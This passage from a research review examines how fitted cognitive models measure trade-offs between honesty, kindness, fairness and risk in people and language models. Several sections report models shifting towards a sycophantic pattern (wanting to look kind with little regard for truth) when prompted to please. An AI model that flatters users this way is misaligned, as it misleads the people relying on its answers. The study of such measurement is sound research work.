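| Goals in the formula | φ when told to be informative | φ when told to be kind | φ when told to be both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing, pleasing, impression | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Informing, impression | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Pleasing, impression | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

All three rows are fitted to the same people's answers. The formula in the bottom row fits badly and can be ignored, but the one in the middle row fits almost as well as the full version and gives a $\phi$ of 0.04 for kind speakers instead of 0.37. A fitted $\phi$ can therefore be interpreted only alongside the formula that produced it, and comparing $\phi$ between two speakers is safe only if the same formula fits both.

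### What the fit found in language models

Murthy and colleagues gave the same scenarios to three families of closed models. In each family, one model answered directly and another wrote out its reasoning first, with a low or medium budget. The pairs were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google, and ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI. Each model picked one of the eight utterances by letter from a shuffled list. The 13 scenarios and 10 pairs of names made 130 questions for each rating.

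The researchers also asked each model yes-or-no questions about what the words mean, such as whether a speaker who gave a cake two stars thought it was "good". The answers determine the literal listener's beliefs. Without this step, a model that merely uses "good" loosely would appear to be giving flattering answers.

When the models were not told what to aim for, those that reasoned had a higher $\phi$. Compared with no reasoning, $\phi$ was 0.228 higher with low reasoning effort and 0.211 higher with medium effort. The reasoning models' replies therefore fit a speaker who wants to seem more informative and less kind. The results for the weights $\omega$ were less consistent across providers. The weight on informing was significantly higher with low effort than with none for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not for Google.

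The models that reasoned were trained separately from those that did not, so the 0.228 may partly reflect the switch from, say, ChatGPT-4o to o4-mini. It therefore doesn't establish that reasoning makes a model blunter. The only comparison within a single model, between low and medium reasoning effort, showed no significant difference.

The clearest results came from telling the models what to aim for, as Yoon and colleagues had done with people. Telling them to be informative raised $\phi$ sharply and produced a high weight on informing, while telling them to make someone feel good lowered both. The parameters moved in the same direction in all three model families, and much further than they did in people. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, take this as a sign that a simple prompt can make models abandon one value for another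 where people would balance the two.

The comparison with people is slightly inexact. Murthy and colleagues replaced zero to three hearts with one to five stars, which suits the online reviews that models learn from. But the formula counts stars directly, so the value for pleasing the listener now spans four units instead of three, and the same weight on it has a larger effect. There is also no human figure to compare with the models' default behaviour, because every human participant was told what to aim for.

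The fit may also help to identify sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Murthy and colleagues predicted that a sycophant would have a low $\phi$ and a high weight on making an impression, but low weights on informing and pleasing. This pattern describes someone who wants to look kind without caring much about the truth or the listener. All three model families moved to this pattern when the prompt described an assistant that wants to make someone feel good, and the change was sharpest between no reasoning and low reasoning. People given a similar instruction kept a substantial weight of 0.31 on pleasing.

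A prompt that asks for flattery is an easy test, and the researchers suggest trying the method on models trained to be sycophantic. Interpreting the pattern also requires distinguishing a wish to please from a wish to look kind, though both lead speakers to choose glowing words. Yoon and colleagues note that speakers who want to look kind are, if anything, more extravagant, so the two weights may be hard to separate from a list of eight replies.

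To check the fit, Murthy and colleagues held back a fifth of the answers and predicted them. The mean squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. On shares that run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.03 means a typical miss of about 17 percentage points. The fitted parameters are therefore informative, but random parameters are a weak baseline. The researchers did not repeat Yoon and colleagues' comparison with simpler formulas, which could have shown whether all three goals are also needed for language models. The held-back answers also came from the same sort of scenario as the rest, so the test can't show whether the weights would hold when a user asks about a business plan.

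### Watching the weights change during training

Murthy and colleagues also used the formula to follow models through post-training. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two feedback datasets with two methods, for a total of eight configurations. UltraFeedback contains AI-generated comparisons that stress truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, while HH-RLHF contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The methods were PPO, which relies on a scoring network, and DPO, which trains on the comparisons directly.

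All the parameters shifted most within the first quarter of training. If that holds for larger models, a developer could spot an unwelcome change in the balance early and stop training. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informing, and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on pleasing. Both results match what the researchers knew each collection emphasised before they fitted the model, which gives some reassurance about the method.

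The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. Qwen kept a higher weight on informing than Llama throughout training, and the two did not converge. Murthy and colleagues suggest that pre-training has a lasting effect, and cite Christian and colleagues, who traced biases in scoring networks to the underlying pre-trained models. But both starting models were "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already post-trained, so the difference could come from that stage as much as from pre-training. Training was also short, with a single pass through each collection, and the scoring network for PPO had learned from parts of both collections, which may have hidden differences between the methods.

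Murthy and colleagues presented this work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but they tested language models from 2025 or shortly before, which developers have since replaced several times. Nobody seems to have published a fit of the politeness formula to the replacements. Later studies have fitted other models of choice to newer systems, and some of these studies show how a fit can go wrong.

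### When a good fit gives a meaningless number

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted prospect theory to the choices that people and language models made between gambles. In prospect theory, losses count for more than gains by a multiplier, usually written $\lambda$. Economists expect a $\lambda$ of roughly 2 for people, meaning that a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the fitted formula matched the choices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, and $\lambda$ was 1,000. The fitted $\lambda$ was also 1,000 for DeepSeek-R1, but 0.01 for GPT-4.1 and 66 for the human participants.

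A $\lambda$ of 1,000 would mean that GPT-5.1 weighs losses 1,000 times as heavily as gains, which is hard to believe. The round number suggests that the fitting program reached its upper limit for $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ is large enough to settle every choice on the list, raising it further changes no prediction, so the data no longer constrain it. Measuring only how well the formula predicted GPT-5.1's choices would not have revealed this problem.

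The estimated parameters can also depend on the fitting procedure. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* compared two ways of fitting the same models of learning to ten sets of decision data. The models fitted in these two ways predicted the decisions almost equally well but had substantially different parameters.

A standard safeguard is parameter recovery. The researcher picks some parameters, uses the formula to generate artificial answers from them, and fits the formula to those answers as if they were a real participant's. If the fit doesn't recover the original parameters, the fitted values for real participants mean little. The example with two utterances would fail this test, because answers generated with $\alpha = 1$ and $\phi = 0.60$ could be fitted with $\alpha = 2$ and $\phi = 0.52$.

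*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports a model of how people and AI systems gather evidence before reaching a conclusion, and the model passed such a test. It helped that the parameters had different effects. Lowering one damaged only the final conclusions, by 39 percentage points, while lowering certain others damaged only the gathering of evidence. In all 38 combinations of participant and condition, the fitted model also predicted held-back choices better than the participant's own average habits did, which is a harder standard to beat than random parameters.

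Murthy and colleagues don't report a recovery test for the politeness formula. They warn that the parameters of a formula with a second-order speaker may be hard to estimate robustly, and that their sampling method may not always give stable and unbiased results. Large differences between prompts are probably reliable despite these problems, but small differences between two weights may not be.

### Fairness, patience and risk

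Economists have been estimating people's preferences from choices for much longer than psychologists have been modelling politeness, and some of them now do the same with language models. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, studied open-weight models in the dictator game. The model divides a pot of money and offers a share $p$ to another player. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing. The researchers valued each offer as

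$$v(p) = (1-p) - g \max(1-2p,\, 0) - h \max(2p-1,\, 0)$$

where $g$ measures dislike of keeping more than half and $h$ dislike of giving more than half away. An even split is worth 0.5 and keeping everything is worth $1-g$, so a player with $g$ above 0.5 prefers to share equally.

The researchers could estimate the formula for nine models, and eight of these had a $g$ between about 1.5 and 3.7. The human figures they use for comparison are between 0.4 and 0.5. On this evidence, most of the models are much fairer than people. Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and the researchers couldn't estimate its $g$ because any low enough value explains this equally well.

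The fairness depended on how the game was presented. Mistral Small 3.1 suggested offering almost nothing when it advised the player, but offered more than 40% when it took the player's role in a scenario told in the third person. Describing the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs pushed most offers towards zero.

Some of the models' explanations suggest a reason. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted" in game theory. That is sound advice for the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game the proposer loses nothing if the other player refuses. Phi 4 may have been repeating advice meant for the ultimatum game, which the formula then represented as a preference for equality because it can only express likes and dislikes.

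Patience was harder to estimate. Cook and colleagues had the models play an unemployed worker who collects a daily benefit and must accept or reject each job offer. The parameter is a discount factor $\delta$, which measures how much tomorrow's money counts compared with today's. Suppose the benefit is $50 a day, jobs pay either $100 or $200 a day forever with equal chance, and today's offer is $100. Accepting is worth $100/(1-\delta)$. Waiting one more day is worth $50 + 150\,\delta/(1-\delta)$, if the worker takes whatever comes next. The two are equal when $\delta = 0.5$, so accepting the job implies a $\delta$ below 0.5 and waiting implies one above it.

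The models' average discount factor $\delta$ mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, money received in ten days is worth only about a tenth as much as money today, which would be extreme impatience in a person. The estimates also varied a lot for the same model and the same wording. Describing the decision as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted nearly every offer, and no discount factor could explain its choices.

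Cook and colleagues sensibly checked whether a preference existed before they measured it. They discarded runs without a clear wage above which the model mostly accepted and below which it mostly refused. The politeness formula includes no such check, and it returns weights for any set of answers, even those of a system with no stable balance between honesty and kindness.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran checks of this kind on twelve models that chose between investments with different returns and risks. They start from the fact that a language model already chooses by softmax, so the scores behind its word probabilities can serve as utilities. Researchers can read these scores directly from an open-weight model instead of sampling thousands of answers. Because the model already uses softmax, a softmax formula fits a one-letter answer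 almost by construction, but the claim that a few goals explain the scores still needs evidence.

All twelve models were averse to risk, though how averse varied between developers. They ranked the investments consistently and nearly always avoided an option that was worse in every respect. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change its score, and adding a plainly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The first speaker's formula rules out this second effect, because it keeps "terrible" three times as common as "good" whether or not "not amazing" is on the list. Murthy and colleagues shuffled their options, which averages out the effect of position but not the effect of which options are listed.

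Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched those levels. This is a kind of recovery test on a real language model, since the researchers knew what level they should find before they measured it. Nobody has yet run such a test for honesty and kindness with the politeness formula.

### Ranking values without a theory of the speaker

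The politeness formula covers three goals. A researcher who writes on the Alignment Forum as Tim tried to rank 3,302 values, using 43,960 questions that Zhang and colleagues had written to set one value against another. An automated grader had scored each answer for how strongly it expressed the two values. Tim treated each question as a contest between its two values and fitted the Bradley–Terry rule, with a correction for questions whose wording favoured one of them. The same rule is used in post-training to turn raters' picks into scores.

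Tim tested the rankings by fitting them to 90% of the contests and predicting the rest, and repeated this 50 times. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 85.6%. A single ranking therefore describes some models well and others poorly. Murthy and colleagues fitted the politeness formula to o4-mini, among other models, and o4-mini's low score here is a reason to doubt that its priorities stay the same across topics.

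The rankings carried over to some extent from single questions to longer conversations, in a small test with 20 pairs of values on four models whose rankings had looked fairly predictive. They didn't help predict refusals. When Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values a model ranked highly, the models generally refused just as often. This may be because training has given them something like fixed rules about refusing, which override other considerations. A formula that adds up weighted goals would misdescribe such a model.

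The grading also has problems. In one question, a volunteer on a cold case asked how police recover deleted files, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details. The grader gave the answer two points out of six for "legal justice" and none for "experience sharing". It would be odd to count this as a win for legal justice, because Claude mostly declined to help. Tim also points out that the Bradley–Terry rule assumes preferences are consistent and don't depend on context, and both assumptions may be false for language models.

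Liu et al. (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, measured a model's ranking of values and also tried to change it. Writing the desired order into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, brought behaviour 14% closer to the target. This effect is moderate compared with the shifts Murthy and colleagues got from a one-line instruction, though their study had only three goals, so there was much less to reorder.

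### Goals chosen for people

Murthy and colleagues acknowledge how much their method depends on its original setting. Psychologists usually build a cognitive model for one kind of situation, and this one covers giving feedback on a friend's work. A chatbot that discusses medical symptoms may face the same conflict between being candid and giving comfort, but researchers would have to work out a new list of possible replies and what each implies.

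The multiple-choice format is another restriction, because a real chatbot can praise the icing and suggest less salt. The researchers tried to move to free text, but smaller models couldn't generate alternative replies covering the whole range from one star to five, and using the models' own probabilities for those replies caused further difficulties. Zhao's *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* tested people and models on both restricted and open-ended tasks. Models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key effects from earlier politeness research. The models that Murthy and colleagues followed through training had about a tenth as many parameters.

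The most basic limit is the choice of goals. Experiments on people support the three goals in the formula, but Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe a language model better. A model might pick "not amazing" because raters in post-training preferred hedged answers, or because the phrase is common in online reviews. The formula has no weight for either reason, so fitting it would attribute the choice to some mixture of informing, pleasing and making an impression. The model's answers alone also can't show whether the fitted weights correspond to anything inside the model.

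Learning the form of the rule as well as its weights reduces the dependence on a fixed list of goals. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project to do this for moral decisions, through what its researchers call "algorithmic moral grammars". They plan to collect people's choices in hundreds of detailed dilemmas, along with audio journals and questionnaires about values, and to use Bayesian program learning to find procedures that could have produced the choices. Such a procedure could express the tallying rule from the kidney example, which a weighted sum of years and dependents cannot. The researchers intend to fit similar models to AI systems and see where the procedures differ. So far they have described their aims and methods but no results, and the plan depends on first finding out which rules people follow.

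## Building decision systems that follow people's own rules

Researchers working on kidney allocation have made some progress in identifying the rules people follow, and several of them want AI systems to decide by those rules. Keswani and colleagues argue that many people would prefer to delegate high-stakes decisions to AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that reports its reasoning faithfully. They call this cognitive alignment. They accept that it may not matter for predicting the weather or debugging code, but they suspect that some people, organisations and governments may trust only this kind of AI to act for them when the stakes are high.

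Each system researchers have built so far handles one narrow kind of choice, unlike the general-purpose AI that others hope will imitate people.

### Two complaints about current methods

Keswani and colleagues complain that nobody can verify the explanations current systems give, whether these are chains of thought or come from tools that explain a finished model from outside. Such a tool usually explains one decision at a time, by finding which facts would have changed the outcome. It might show that waiting time made the difference without showing whether the system counted every year or only checked who had waited longer. Users may also not understand the explanations. Keswani and colleagues cite Siu and colleagues' finding that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of methods for explaining AI on whether people understand them.

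They also criticize systems that are simple enough to read. Designers of these systems often assume that people decide by adding up weighted facts, and then fit the weights without checking that assumption.

Keswani and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that even the best neural networks work at a different level of abstraction from human reasoning. This counts against the view, held by some people, that networks already reason like humans because they resemble the brain. Even if artificial neurons do resemble biological ones, that would not give a physician the familiar facts and priorities they need to recognise the reasoning.

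### What a linear formula misses

To model how someone allocates kidneys, researchers first collect choices. Boerstler and colleagues showed people 60 pairs of hypothetical patients a day for ten days, and asked each time who should get the only available kidney. The usual next step is to give each patient a score

$$r(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

where each $x_i$ is a fact about the patient, such as the number of dependents, and each $w_i$ is its weight. Researchers find the weights by fitting the Bradley–Terry rule to the person's choices. The score is a linear utility, so a second dependent always adds as much as the first.

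Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States and found that many did not think in this way. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, chose one patient from each of three pairs, and explained their reasons. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed a fact before weighing it. One participant thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and so considered only whether a patient had any dependents. Others considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

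People also combined the facts in different ways. Some decided hard cases on a single fact, such as years of life gained, while others gave each patient points. One person gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, and a formula with fixed weights cannot represent that rule.

The linear formula may still fit some people. When the researchers described five strategies, many participants said that weighing the facts best matched their thinking, though they couldn't give precise weights. Participants also tended to confuse how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Each person made only three choices, so the researchers could not check whether the stated rules predicted what people did.

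An invented example shows how a linear formula can nearly match a threshold rule. Suppose a physician gives each patient one point per decade of life a transplant would add, plus 1.5 points if the patient has any dependents. A linear formula fitted to the physician's choices also gives one point per decade, but adds 0.8 points for each dependent. The table lists six hard cases, in which patient A has more dependents and patient B would gain more years of life.

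| Patient A | Patient B | Physician's choice | Linear formula's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, 1 decade | 0 dependents, 2 decades | A (2.5 to 2) | B (1.8 to 2) |
| 1 dependent, 1 decade | 0 dependents, 3 decades | B (2.5 to 3) | B (1.8 to 3) |
| 2 dependents, 1 decade | 0 dependents, 2 decades | A (2.5 to 2) | A (2.6 to 2) |
| 2 dependents, 1 decade | 0 dependents, 3 decades | B (2.5 to 3) | B (2.6 to 3) |
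| 2 dependents, 1 decade | 1 dependent, 2 decades | B (2.5 to 3.5) | B (2.6 to 2.8) |
| 2 dependents, 1 decade | 1 dependent, 3 decades | B (2.5 to 4.5) | B (2.6 to 3.8) |

The two disagree only in the top row. No single weight per dependent would match the physician in every row, because the top row requires a weight above 1 and the fifth row requires a weight below 1.

If patients have up to two dependents and one to three decades of life to gain, there are nine possible patients and 36 possible pairs. The physician has a preference in 33 of them, and the linear formula matches it in 31, or 94%. A developer could easily miss that the formula differs from the physician's own rule. It counts a second child as worth 0.8 decades of life, while the physician gives a second child no weight at all. It would also score a parent of five who would gain one decade above a childless patient who would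 gain three, by 5 points to 3, though the physician would choose the childless patient.

### Learning the rule as well as the weights

Cousins and colleagues let the data determine how each fact counts. Instead of multiplying a fact by a weight, their method learns a separate score $h_i$ for each value the fact can take. The probability of choosing patient $a$ over patient $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

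For the invented physician, the scores for zero, one and two dependents would be 0, 1.5 and 1.5. If the scores for every fact rise in equal steps, the formula becomes the linear one. The method requires each set of scores to move in a single direction, so if one dependent counts for more than none, two can't count for less than one. The method can also let one fact change how the others count.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about choice. The order in which the patients appear should not matter. Comparing Ana with Ben, and Ben with Carl, should settle how Ana compares with Carl. The effect of changing two facts should follow from the effects of changing each separately, except where one fact sets the context for another.

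They tested the method on five simulated decision-makers and on choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's choices and used it to predict the remaining 30%, repeating this 20 times.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear formula | 90% | 89% | 85% |
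| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The readable model was at least as accurate as the neural network in this task, although critics of cognitive alignment argue that such alignment must reduce accuracy. But for real people it barely improved on the linear formula, so these results give little reason to think that it describes their reasoning better. The patients in the study of 15 people had zero, one or two dependents. A threshold and a straight line make similar predictions in that range, as the invented physician shows. Patients with four or five dependents would provide a stronger test.

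Tests on simulated decision-makers show that the method can find a threshold when there is one. One simulated decision-maker gave a point for having any dependents and another point for waiting more than six years, with some randomness added. The learned scores rose at both thresholds, which were hard to see in the linear formula or the decision tree.

The method had no such advantage for the simulated decision-maker who counted how many facts favoured each patient. The formula cannot express this kind of tallying. Suppose three patients would gain 5, 10 and 15 years. In any pair, tallying gives one point to the patient who would gain more years, however large the difference. But if the learned scores put 10 years one point above 5, and 15 years one point above 10, they must put 15 years two points above 5. This limitation matters because some people in the interviews did tally.

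For one real participant, the learned scores suggested that dependents and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly mattered. The first dependent counted for much more than the second, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. This description is more detailed than the linear formula's, but the evidence for it is thin. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, against 76% for the linear formula, and both figures varied by four or five points between repetitions. Nobody asked the participant whether the description was right. The interviews were a separate study, so the researchers couldn't compare a person's own account with a rule fitted to that person's choices. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether users understand and trust the models.

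### Putting a person's values into the formula

In other systems, people state their values directly. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes one for everyday situations at home. Given a description of the situation, a neural network scores each possible action from −1 to 1 on curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. A written formula then ranks the actions using these scores and the importance the user gives each value. A user who raises the importance of fairness can trace how this changes the ranking.

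The researchers asked 40 people to rate the six values and rank actions in 11 scenarios. The system's top action matched the person's first choice 46% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-4o mini, the best of the language models given the same ratings. Without the ratings the figure fell to 32%, so people's stated values helped predict their choices. A second measure compares the top one, top two, top three and so on in the predicted and actual rankings, and averages the overlap. The system scored 73% and GPT-4o mini 67%, but a random ranking of ten actions would score 55% on average.

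Both of Keswani and colleagues' complaints apply to this system. The network that scores the actions is opaque, so if it rates an action 0.9 for fairness, the user can't find out why. It learned from scenarios and scores that GPT-4 generated and people reviewed. The formula is readable, but its designers took it from a standard method of decision analysis and tuned it to fit human choices, so it may not resemble how anyone weighs fairness against security.

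*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu et al., 2025) compared an explicit procedure with language models. For each insurance plan, the procedure looks up similar past cases, estimates how much tolerance for risk the choice implies, and picks the plan closest to the client's own tolerance. The procedure and GPT-4 each chose the right plan 89.2% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 89.5% of the time. For a moderately cautious client, the procedure did better than both models. One possible reason is that a developer can enter a risk tolerance of 0.5 into the procedure, but has to describe it to a language model in words.

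The clients were three invented profiles, and the researchers used a neural network to work out the risk tolerance each plan implied. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit procedure can follow a stated preference about as well as a language model can, but not that real people choose insurance this way.

### Whether people want AI that reasons as they do

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary kinds of AI. Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately explain how it reached its output. Machine-Reasoning AI and Human-Reasoning AI both can. Machine-Reasoning AI's reasoning can feel foreign, while Human-Reasoning AI's reasoning mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem". The researchers told participants to assume all three were equally accurate.

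Most respondents (86.6%) said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, though this is a weak test because a single scenario was enough. When the researchers then asked about 16 specific uses, a statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical resources, bail decisions and the choice of military targets. People leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, analysing investment risk and spotting card fraud, and towards Process-Hidden AI for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather.

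The wording probably helped Human-Reasoning AI, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and the other descriptions have no compliments. The phrase also describes a sensible person in general, who may not reason as the respondent does. Many of the scenarios people wrote down called only for an explanation, which Machine-Reasoning AI would also provide. For example, one respondent wrote, "I would prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion."

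A further question, about self-driving cars and kidneys, separated these motives better. People ranked six systems that would match their own decisions equally often but differed in how easy they were to understand and adjust. Human-Reasoning AI that was easy to understand and adjust came first. The version that users couldn't adjust came second, ahead of Machine-Reasoning AI that was both easy to understand and adjustable. This suggests that people value familiar reasoning for its own sake. However, the survey described the unadjustable machine's reasoning as "very different from the one you would want to use" and the adjustable machine's in similar terms, which would discourage most people from choosing either.

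Because the survey assumed equal accuracy, it can isolate the effect of reasoning but can't show how much accuracy people would give up for it. Most respondents rated accuracy as essential for the cars and kidneys. Just over a quarter rated it essential that a system decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter called this very desirable. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI. Deciding as they would scored 0.37 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. The difference was 0.80 points for a clear explanation and 0.76 for correcting the user's errors and biases.

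Survey respondents chose which AI they preferred, but could not choose to leave the decision to a human. In one experiment from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), with 302 participants, the average preference for AI was 34 when its role was to make moral decisions and 47 when its role was to check that others followed moral rules. About half of those who considered the decision-making role mentioned that moral situations are unique. Of the 20 people in the kidney interviews, 13 thought AI could be useful, but 17 urged caution and recommended substantial human oversight.

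Keswani and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the survey, a study by Chanda and colleagues in which dermatologists trusted an AI's skin cancer diagnoses more when its explanations overlapped with their own. This is a correlation, and such trust is not always warranted, because a doctor and a system that look at the same features may also overlook the same ones.

### Copying people's mistakes

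AI that reasons as its user does might reproduce the user's errors. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who had to choose a recipient after a phone call at 3 a.m. The surgeon was groggy, had only minutes to decide, had no time to check the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Few people would want an AI to learn from a decision made under those conditions.

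People are also inconsistent when they are alert. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants some pairs of patients more than once over the ten days and found that many changed their choice, especially in cases they found difficult. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which facts mattered while explaining their reasons, and six lacked confidence in their decisions. A single rule fitted to a person's choices would have to average over such changes.

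Keswani and colleagues acknowledge work by Wilder and colleagues suggesting that an AI that reasons differently from people can catch errors they miss and so improve their joint performance. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence to the contrary. Some critics would judge AI only by how well it performs, and Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria. But kidney allocation has no agreed right answer to measure performance against, so physicians have to judge the reasoning itself.

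To address human error, they argue that AI should follow a person's considered judgement, the reasoning that person would endorse with enough time and information. Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on both papers, had earlier outlined with Skorburg how researchers might estimate this. Researchers would first ask people which facts should and should not count. Most people in the pair's preliminary surveys agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, so the system would not receive these facts. Since a postcode can reveal race or wealth, researchers would also compare how often otherwise similar Black and white patients were chosen.

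Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would test for ignorance by giving people more information and seeing whether their choices changed. They would test for confusion by varying how many facts people had to consider. Someone who gives patients' drinking a lot of weight when comparing them on nine facts, but not when comparing them on three, may have been overwhelmed. The researchers had not tried all of these tests.

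The proposed model is meant to help the surgeon, who would still make the decision. It would be trained on hundreds of the surgeon's own judgements and corrected for ignorance, confusion and bias. The surgeon would choose a patient and then consult the model. If its choice matched, the surgeon could be more confident, and if it didn't, the surgeon would have a reason to reflect further or ask an ethics committee.

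A disagreement could mean that the model had corrected a lapse, or that it had left out something the surgeon noticed. The surgeon's past choices can't show which happened, because the correction is meant to depart from some of them. Someone has to decide which choices were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that behaviour alone isn't enough to decide this. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely on the person's own standards. If people change their choice after learning a fact that they consider relevant, the later choice better reflects their values. This is convincing when people lacked information but less so when they were confused, since the authors admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. The interviewee who gave waiting time more weight when patients were otherwise similar might have been confused, or might have been following a sensible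 rule.

The formula that Cousins and colleagues use already idealises people's decisions to some extent. It assumes that the order in which patients appear doesn't matter, so it treats a physician's tendency to favour whichever patient is on the left as noise. Most physicians would probably welcome that correction. But Cousins and colleagues recognise that a system built this way may match an idealised version of a person's reasoning instead of the process the person actually uses.

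### How close the match must be

Keswani and colleagues leave open how similar the reasoning has to be, and in what respects. "Thinks like me" could refer to the facts a person considers, the principles behind them or the way the person combines them. They propose starting with the facts that people consciously weigh in a particular decision, because interviews with clinicians suggest that users look for these.

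Some differences between a person and a system deciding for them may matter much more than others. In research by Borders and colleagues, military medics were willing to delegate decisions about whom to treat first to someone who would accept somewhat more or less personal risk than they would. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured patients from their own group. An overall similarity score could hide this, because a system might match a medic on nearly everything and still break the one rule the medic considers absolute.

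Collecting enough data from each user is another obstacle. Cousins and colleagues used more than 300 choices per person to fit their models, even though each patient was described by only four or five facts. Keswani and colleagues propose starting with narrow uses and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices, which might reduce the number of choices needed. People can misreport their reasons, so researchers would check them against other evidence, for instance by changing a fact that someone called decisive to see if their choice changes.

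They also want users to be able to edit the result. A physician could look at a graph of how much each additional dependent counts, see that the line keeps rising after the first, and flatten it. The system would then follow the edited rule, even where the physician's past choices did not follow it.

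## How accurately language models simulate human decisions

A rule fitted to one physician's choices about kidneys applies only to kidneys, and researchers need hundreds of choices to fit it. A language model can respond to almost any question, so some researchers use one as a human simulator, a system that predicts what a person would say or do. This would save a lot of work if the model's answers matched people's, but so far they match only in some respects. A simulator's score also depends heavily on how researchers measure the match.

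### Three ways to make a simulator

The easiest method is to describe a person in the prompt. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tell a model to imagine that it is someone who, for example, "greatly values power", and then give it psychological questionnaires. Other researchers describe a person's age, nationality or education.

A longer prompt can include the person's history. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the World Values Survey, which holds 290 facts and opinions for each of 97,220 people. A language model turned 232 of a person's answers into a life story. Separate prompts then predicted the remaining answers from the person's beliefs, feelings and habits, and a final prompt reconciled the predictions. ValueSim was over 10% more accurate than looking up the past answers most relevant to each question, and its accuracy rose as it received more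 of a person's history. The test covered only answers to the same survey, so it doesn't show whether a life story predicts what someone does.

The most demanding method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on records of human choices. This requires a lot of data, but the model can learn habits that nobody thought to describe.

### What counts as a good match

The obvious measure of accuracy, how often the simulator picks what the person picked, can favour a simulator that ignores disagreement between people. Suppose 100 people choose between two kidney patients, with 83 choosing Ana and 17 choosing Carl. The table compares three simulators that have no information about the individuals.

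| Simulator's probability of choosing Ana | Expected agreement with a person | Average log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 0.79 |
| 83% | 72% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

The simulator that nearly always predicts "Ana" matches the typical choice and matches individual answers most often, but its output doesn't show that 17 people chose otherwise. The simulator in the middle row reproduces the split exactly but matches individual answers less often, because it sometimes predicts "Carl" for someone who chose Ana.

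The log score is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the simulator gave to the choice the person made. Pre-training minimises the same quantity for words. The log score heavily penalises a simulator for giving almost no probability to a choice the person made, so here the overconfident simulator does worse than a coin flip.

Numerical answers have the same problem. If half of a group rates the importance of a patient's drinking at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 8, a simulator that always answers 5 gets the average right. A hospital that relied on it would adopt a rating that nobody gave and would not learn that the group was divided.

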